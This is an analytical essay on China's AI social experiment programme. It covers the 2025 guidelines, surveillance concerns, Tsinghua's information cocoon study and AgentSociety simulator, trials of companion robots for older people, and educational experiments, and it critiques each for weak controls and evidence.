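The CAC and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees standards, published guidelines for the whole field on 10 June 2025. SESEC's *China Guidelines for Building Smart Society and Governance Framework*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives that date, although the guidelines themselves are dated April. Two weeks later, Guo Yong of Tsinghua told the UN forum that the guidelines would be available to the public "soon", apparently unaware that they already were.

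Besides the three-stage protocol for running an experiment, *智能社会发展与治理标准化指引（2025版）* contains a plan for future standards on terminology, principles, applications, research methods and evaluation. The applications include uses in schools, hospitals, care homes, factories, sports grounds and courts. The guidelines treat standards as an important product of the experiments, since they allow findings to be applied in places that took no part. For instance, if a trial showed that a companion robot was collecting too much data on older people, a standard could set a limit that every manufacturer would be expected to follow.

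The guidelines also offer norms for the bases, under which an evaluation should look at five things: how well the organisers built the setting, how they organised the work, how they handled risk and ethics review, whether they carried out their plan, and what results they produced and put to use. A base could do well on all five even if its study cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes. The planned evaluation standards would cover the accuracy of measurement, which suggests the authorities are aware of this gap.

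Tsinghua's part in the guidelines is uncertain. Guo mentioned research by Tsinghua and the China National Institute of Standardization in connection with them, but Digital Watch's transcript is garbled at that point, and the guidelines name neither institution. Tsinghua was very likely involved in some way, because the guidelines' three levels, three-stage experiments and vocabulary are so close to the work of Su Jun's team.

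The State Council backed the programme again in August 2025. Its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, a plan to spread AI through the whole economy, included a one-sentence instruction to officials to "carry out AI social experiments in depth", but did not mention the 92 bases. Speakers at the institute's forum in October 2026 discussed the programme's history and new experiments on AI agents at length, but 肖's report of the event mentions no second round of bases and no renewal of the first. The experiments are continuing, but it is unclear whether the titles that the ministries awarded in 2021 have an end date or whether a base can lose its title.

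### Testing AI and promoting it

At the UN forum in 2025, Su Jun described the scheme as "a nationwide artificial intelligence application program" with 92 "application" bases. The description fits, although the wording itself may not mean much, since Su was speaking English and the official Chinese name says "experiment". The science ministry wanted its zones to improve AI "through large-scale applications" and to produce practices for others to copy, and Pingding announced a building programme. Su also told the forum that technology innovation was "the one and only selection" in the face of AI's risks. That view leaves little room for finding, after a trial, that a town would be better off without a system.

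Su Jun's figures also support this. According to Digital Watch's transcript, the programme had more than 2,000 application scenarios and about 30,000 participants, or roughly 15 people per scenario. If the participants are the people the researchers are studying, most of the studies are far too small to detect anything but a huge effect. More likely they are the staff, engineers and researchers who run the applications, in which case the figure measures the programme's level of activity rather than the number of people it has studied.

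Promotion and testing can go together. Hospitals test drugs that their makers want to sell, and a scholar studying AI in a real town hall has to work with officials who want it there. Because of the close tie to government, someone may also act on the findings. But drug trials work because regulators can refuse approval and rules govern how failures are reported. A local government that has won a national title and hopes to become a model for others has a strong incentive to report success, and the 2025 guidelines do not require it to publish unfavorable results.

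The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Since the government has already decided that the country will adopt AI widely, the experiments can now influence only how it is used in places like schools and clinics, and what protection people get.

### How much of this was the institute's doing?

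Su Jun told the 2026 forum that intelligent society governance had grown from a vague academic concept into a national strategy. Wang Qinmin, who chairs the national expert committee on e-government, gave a similar account of the appeal. Wang is well placed to know, but spoke as a guest of the institute.

The dates are consistent with the scholars' account. They made their appeal in spring 2019, the ministry issued its guidelines in August, and the bases followed two years later. Su Jun and Huang Cui's newspaper article, the fullest early statement of the idea, appeared only in December 2019, so it cannot have inspired the first guidelines. If the scholars persuaded the ministry, they did so through the appeal or in private.

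The government also wanted research of this kind before the appeal. The State Council warned about jobs, privacy and social ethics in its 2017 AI plan. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that several disciplines should work together to study the legal, ethical and social problems of AI, in a speech reprinted in *智慧教育资讯*. The ministry's 2019 guidelines cite Xi's instructions and the plan as their basis. They do not mention the appeal, although an official notice would not normally credit a group of professors.

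Most plausibly, leaders wanted research on the social effects of AI, and Su Jun's group offered them a method and a name for it at the right moment. There is good evidence that the group influenced the method, since Su Jun led the expert group and the three levels appear in later official texts. There is much less evidence that the programme would not have happened without the group. A draft of the guidelines with the scholars' comments, or a memoir by one of the officials involved, could settle this, but neither is public.

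### Surveillance and the view from abroad

Foreign specialists disagreed about what the 2025 guidelines were. Trivium China's *CAC establishes ethical framework for AI research* (2025), a note by a consultancy on Chinese policy, called them "unusual" and presented them as standards for researchers who study AI's impact on society. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of technology rules, classes them as a testing requirement for AI development, which is too strong for an optional document. SESEC summarises the contents without judging them. All three are short notices about the guidelines and none evaluates the bases, so an argument about surveillance has to start from the Chinese texts.

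Those texts give some grounds for concern. The informatisation plan puts the experiments in its section on public safety, directly after a section on policing that calls for wider use of image recognition and for AI that predicts crime. The police programme is separate from the experiments, but the two appear in the same chapter and use some of the same technology. A study that improves how well cameras detect fires could also help them detect protests.

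In the plan for standards in *智能社会发展与治理标准化指引（2025版）*, the entry on neighbourhood government covers security surveillance systems, points schemes for residents, and "grid management", in which officials divide a district into small cells and assign staff to watch over each one. The stated purpose is to make government more efficient and better at identifying information, assessing risk and giving early warning. The entries on elder care, sport and education include protecting older people's information, securing fitness data and preventing internet addiction, respectively. The neighbourhood entry includes no such protection for the residents the state is watching.

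Officials would reply that the guidelines' general principles apply everywhere. These require respect for personal liberty and property, clear notice to users, an easy way to leave a service, and an alternative for people who cannot or do not want to use the technology. They also call for accountability and forbid malicious use. Supporters could add that the informatisation plan orders research into privacy, and that a country that is going to install these systems anyway is better off studying them.

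The last point is fair, and it is the best argument for having the bases. But the principles suit someone choosing an app, and residents do not choose the grid system on their street. The programme could address this concern by running an experiment on surveillance itself. Researchers would compare similar neighbourhoods with and without the cameras, ask residents whether they felt safer or merely watched, and publish the results even if the police disliked them.

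## What have the studies found?

The most substantial result connected with Su Jun's team came from a study of recommendation algorithms, not from the experiment bases. Tsinghua's electronic engineers led the study, and Su Jun and Zhang Fang of the School of Public Policy and Management co-authored it. The same partners later built a simulated society. The institute's own field studies are at an earlier stage and have produced much less evidence.

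### Information cocoons

The engineers studied how far recommendation algorithms narrow what people see. Piao Jinghua, a doctoral student, and Liu Jiazhen, a postdoctoral researcher, led the work in Li Yong's research group and published it in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system*. All the grants the university lists came from public research programmes.

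The team analysed the behaviour of 570 million users of news and video services. It measured the variety of what each person viewed by information entropy, for which the standard formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of a person's viewing that falls in category i. Suppose someone divides their time equally among four categories. Their entropy is 2 bits. If they later spend 70 percent of it on one category and 10 percent on each of the others, it drops to about 1.36 bits. After a year of use, entropy had fallen for more than 57 percent of active users.

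The 57 percent figure is less dramatic than it sounds, though Tsinghua University presents it as a sign of how severe the problem is. If everyone's entropy drifted up and down at random, about half of users would show a fall. The reported share is only seven percentage points higher, although with so many users, chance cannot explain the difference. The 57 percent also includes falls of any size, so a person whose feed narrowed slightly counts the same as one who ended up watching a single kind of video.

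It is also hard to tell how much of the narrowing the algorithm caused. People who join a video service may sample widely at first and then settle on a few favourites, as they do with television channels. A comparison group whose feeds didn't depend on their past choices would help separate the algorithm's effect from this settling.

The team's explanation is a feedback loop between the person and the algorithm. The algorithm offers items similar to those the person has liked before. Clicks lead it to offer more of the same, and rejections lead it to offer less. Using methods from statistical physics, the researchers simulated this loop, starting from the news and video data, and found three states: diverse viewing, partial cocoons and deep cocoons. Near a threshold, a small change in how closely the algorithm matches past tastes could move the whole system abruptly from one state to another.

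Based on the model, a platform might remedy the problem by matching content less closely to users or by responding more strongly when someone rejects an item. But in its announcement, the university says the field still lacks effective solutions, and it does not propose one. The obvious next step would be an AI social experiment in the strict sense, in which a platform changes the feeds of some randomly chosen users and compares those users with the rest.

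Other researchers have looked for remedies that do not depend on the platforms. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) describes a way for users to reword their posts so that software that sorts posts by opinion classifies them differently, while human readers still understand them the same way. This is meant to help the posts reach people whose feeds would otherwise filter them out.

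Tsinghua University also gives a political reason for the research, saying that extreme opinions about celebrities or public events can become a tool for "ideological infiltration". A feed that mixed sport, cooking and news could have high entropy because of its range of subjects and still present only one political view. Officials who worried mainly about infiltration might be satisfied with such a feed.

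The university calls the study the first to reveal how cocoons emerge, but the general idea is older. *Information Cocoons in Online Navigation* (Hou, Pan and colleagues, 2021) described how search engines and recommender systems narrow people's view by selecting content based on their past records. The 2023 study's newer contributions are the scale of its data and its account of tipping points. *Content Fuzzing* cites the study as one explanation of cocoons, so researchers elsewhere are using it, although a citation does not test the result. The team has put its code and data online so others can test it.

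### A simulated society

Two years later, most of the same people tried to simulate a whole society. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator with more than 10,000 agents, each run by a large language model. The four corresponding authors are Su Jun, Zhang Fang, Li Yong and the economist Rong Ke, and most of the authors were again electronic engineers.

Each agent has a fixed profile of age, gender, education and personality, and a changing state that covers its emotions, money and relationships. The designers took the rules linking needs to actions from psychology and economics. One source was Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which people attend to hunger and safety before friendship and esteem. The agents travel around a simulated city, work, shop and talk to one another in ordinary language. This is more realistic than older simulations, which often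 reduced a person's opinion to a number and a conversation to an equation.

The researchers count 5 million interactions in total and report an average of 500 per agent per day. At that rate, 10,000 agents would reach the total in one simulated day.

Piao and colleagues tried the simulator on five subjects: political polarisation, the spread of inflammatory messages, a universal basic income, the effects of a hurricane, and urban sustainability. They could survey and interview the agents and change the agents' circumstances. They then compared the outcomes with real-world findings and report that the two agree, which they take as evidence that the simulator captures human behaviour and the mechanisms behind it.

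Agreement with known results is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text used to train language models very probably includes accounts of basic income trials and of what people do in hurricanes. An agent may therefore reproduce a finding because it was in the model's training text. A match in outcomes also does not establish the mechanism, since a simulation can arrive at the right total for the wrong reasons. Predicting the result of an unfinished study would be a much better test.

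Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* reports related evidence from elsewhere in the university. Li Ning's team at the School of Economics and Management found that language models reproduced the results of scenario-based experiments in psychology and management with high consistency. In these experiments, people read about a situation and say how they would respond, and language models should do best at this kind of task. The result may not extend to how people live with a new technology for three years, particularly if nobody has done so before and the models have no accounts to learn from.

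Piao and colleagues write in their abstract that simulation "replaces costly and logistically challenging traditional experiments". But Su Jun told a newspaper in October 2026 that theory and technical simulation alone could not answer questions about AI in people's homes, and that the answers had to come from real life. He is right, because a simulated pensioner can't become lonelier. The simulator is probably more useful for deciding which field experiments are worth running, and for studying disasters that would be unethical to stage.

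The journal iFuture accepted Piao and colleagues' article in July 2026, three months after receiving it. By then the project had a successor. 网易's *清华团队推出「硅基社会实验室」AgentSociety²* (2026) describes a system in which language models also act as "AI social scientists". They search the literature, suggest hypotheses, design an experiment, run it on the simulated participants and draft the paper. A human researcher can revise the work at key points. One suggested use is testing whether recommendation systems strengthen information cocoons.

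It is unclear whether Su Jun's team took part in this second version. The engineers clearly did, since 网易 credits "a Tsinghua team" and the code is in the same online account as the cocoon study's code. The new arrangement also adds a risk. If similar models propose the hypothesis, simulate the participants and interpret the data, they may all make the same error about how people behave, and nothing inside the system would expose it.

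### Robots in older people's homes

The institute's main field study follows older people for three years after putting AI devices in their homes. Su Jun heads the project with Zhou Chaonan, the chair of the institute's partner company Range, and Zhang Fang manages it. The project, whose name means "social experiment on AI agents serving people", began in Beijing in 2025 and is meant to reach 300 to 500 households across China.

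Zhang Ming and Chen Zhuoyu (2026) visited some of them for Zhejiang Daily and described the project in *陪伴之外，智能体将改变什么* ("Beyond companionship, what will AI agents change?"). The first two sites were a neighbourhood of retired academics at Tsinghua and a village on the edge of Beijing. In early August 2026 the team added 30 households in Hangzhou, mostly people living alone or couples whose children had left home.

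Each Hangzhou household received two machines. One, less than 40 centimetres tall, plays chess with a mechanical arm. The other tells stories, chats and answers everyday questions. The researchers want to know whether older people will use the machines, whether their mood and quality of life improve, and how their relations with family and neighbours change. Jie Yulong, a postdoctoral researcher on the team, also hopes to see whether people who learn to use the machines start teaching others and taking part in neighbourhood affairs.

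The team took more care over consent and privacy than the official guideline for such experiments requires. Participants signed a consent form after hearing what the study was for and how the team would use their data, and they can leave at any time. The devices do not record video or collect facial data. The team does not keep full conversations and mainly counts how often people use the devices.

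After two months, most households kept the devices in the living room, and the older people could operate them without help. When asked whether the machine was more like an appliance or "a partner with some ideas of its own", most chose the partner. Some found the talking device too quiet, and people used it less after it misunderstood their strong local accents. The chess machine, which has a clearer voice and a more definite purpose, was more popular in many homes.

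These are early impressions, and Zhejiang Daily gives no figures for mood, health or social contact. The households are also unlikely to be typical, because neighbourhood workers went door to door looking for suitable people who were willing to take part. Each participant receives two robots for free and will keep them afterwards, so they may be reluctant to criticise the machines to the people who brought them.

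About ten years ago, Hangzhou's social welfare centre bought an earlier set of care robots. Residents enjoyed talking to them at first, then tired of the repetitive conversation and awkward controls, and in less than two years the robots stood unused. Today's machines talk far better, but the episode shows why a favourable report after two months is weak evidence and why it is sensible to continue for three years.

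The comparison is the weakest part of the design, as far as Zhejiang Daily describes it. The team says it will use its data for comparative analysis, but the article mentions no similar households without robots. That comparison would matter because older people's health and social lives change a good deal in three years even without a robot.

Since the project is adding households in stages, it could solve this fairly cheaply. It could recruit 400 households at once, choose half at random to receive the machines immediately, and give them to the others a year later. With n households in each group, the smallest difference that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting (at the usual 5 percent level of significance) is roughly

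2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations,

where the standard deviation measures how much individuals ordinarily differ. With 200 in each group this is 0.28, which would be enough to pick up a fairly modest improvement in mood. Dividing the 30 Hangzhou households into two groups of 15 would raise it to about 1.0, and the researchers would miss anything short of a transformation.

The choice of machines also limits the findings. A Beijing research institute on care for older people found that older people most urgently want a robot to help them use the toilet, bathe, eat, dress and move about. Neither machine does any of this. A good result would show that older people welcome a chess partner and a talking companion, but not that AI can relieve a carer who gets up five times a night.

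An affiliate of Range in Hangzhou carries out the fieldwork and passes participants' complaints on to the manufacturers. This should improve the products, but the machines may change during the study as a result. The arrangement also gives a company with an interest in AI agents a role in collecting the evidence about them. Readers would have less reason to worry about that if the team published its analysis plan before the main results are in. The team could also publish a forecast from AgentSociety's simulated pensioners at the same time and later compare it with the results.

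### Experiments in schools

Nineteen of the specialised bases are in education, and their work is better documented than work in most other fields. Much of the documentation comes from *智慧教育资讯*, the Beijing Normal University newsletter. Beijing Normal University's own projects are separate from Su Jun's institute, though he has lectured at the university's training courses.

Tong Lili's test of 100 educational apps was called a social experiment but was mainly software testing. It found that the apps matched exercises to pupils' earlier mistakes reasonably well and had fewer advertising links than six months earlier. However, some companies protected personal data poorly, and some apps still crashed or installed unwanted extras.

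Tong's group has run a longer programme since 2016, testing about 150 popular apps a year. The group says its reports to officials and companies have made the apps easier to use and reduced their advertising, with average improvements of more than 30 percent. But in 2019 eight government departments ordered a clean-up of educational apps, including compulsory registration and a special enforcement campaign. This gave companies a strong reason to remove advertising whether or not a university had tested their apps.

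In a part of the same programme that was closer to an experiment, the researchers compared 1,800 randomly sampled lessons at ten secondary and ten primary schools between 2019 and 2021. They report that teachers supported by the researchers' monitoring system better understood when to use intelligent tools, and that pupils' interest did not turn into "technology worship". The summary in *智慧教育资讯* gives no scores for either group. Sampling lessons at random also does not randomly assign the support to teachers, so those who took it up may already have been more thoughtful about technology.

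When the education bases described their work at a meeting in April 2022, most presented plans. Huang Cui, who co-wrote the original case for AI social experiments with Su Jun, reported on the Zhejiang University base's organisation, expert committee and academic events. Peking University's base proposed to look for early signs of unfairness and to write rules on which AI products may enter schools, which could be valuable. Central China Normal University's base planned to study the "positive" effect of a digital teaching assistant on courses and learning, which assumes in advance that the effect is positive.

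*智慧教育资讯* also describes a better-designed study, an American trial of algebra courses built on tutoring software in 73 high schools and 74 middle schools. Researchers matched similar schools in pairs and randomly gave the software to one school in each pair. In the first year the software had no effect on results. In the second it clearly raised high school results, by enough to move an average pupil up about eight percentile points, which a one-year study would have missed. The middle school results were too uncertain to show an effect.

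The newsletter's editors comment on a South Korean trial of "flipped" classrooms, in which pupils watch lectures at home and use lesson time for discussion. They doubt the result because every participant was in the experimental group. They add that a television crew filmed the whole trial, which may have produced a Hawthorne effect. Both criticisms are fair, and the first also applies to much of the Chinese work.

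### Ten stories and two textbooks

Su Jun and Zhou Chaonan's book of ten cases, *Chinese Stories of Intelligent Society Development and Governance*, is the broadest account of the bases' work. Su told the UN forum in June 2025 that the book drew on his team's first study in several cities, including Ordos in Inner Mongolia. According to Digital Watch's transcript, the cases include fairer schooling in remote mountain areas, workplace safety, local government and public health. He stressed that ordinary people had created the AI applications in these cases, and said that AI had improved their quality of life.

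He gave no measurements to support this and did not mention control groups. Guo Yong of Tsinghua called the ten cases "typical", but a team choosing ten of more than 2,000 scenarios to publish in a book will naturally choose successes. Even if only one in a hundred scenarios had gone well, the team would have had more than 20 successes to choose from.

Another speaker, Dou Guimei, the principal of Tsinghua's primary school, described how pupils use data platforms, solar panels and a "smart" sports field to monitor their environment. Dou said that the school had sent a low-carbon proposal to more than 10,000 students around the world, but did not say whether the school now uses less energy.

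Case studies can still be valuable when they explain how something worked or why it nearly failed. It is hard to judge whether these do from the launch, where the authors presented an executive summary. Su Jun said that Springer would publish the book in 2026. It is not certain that it has come out, and 肖's report of the institute's October 2026 forum names the institute's other recent books but not this one.

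The other two books are *智能社会研究*, which sets out the theory of the intelligent society, and the textbook *智能社会治理教程* ("A Course in Intelligent Society Governance"). Together with Su Jun and Huang Cui's earlier review of social experiments, they give students a vocabulary and a method. At the forum, Gu Binglin praised both books and the household experiment as achievements of the institute, but he is not an outside assessor because he co-chairs its academic advisory committee. He also urged the institute to make its social experiments more solid.
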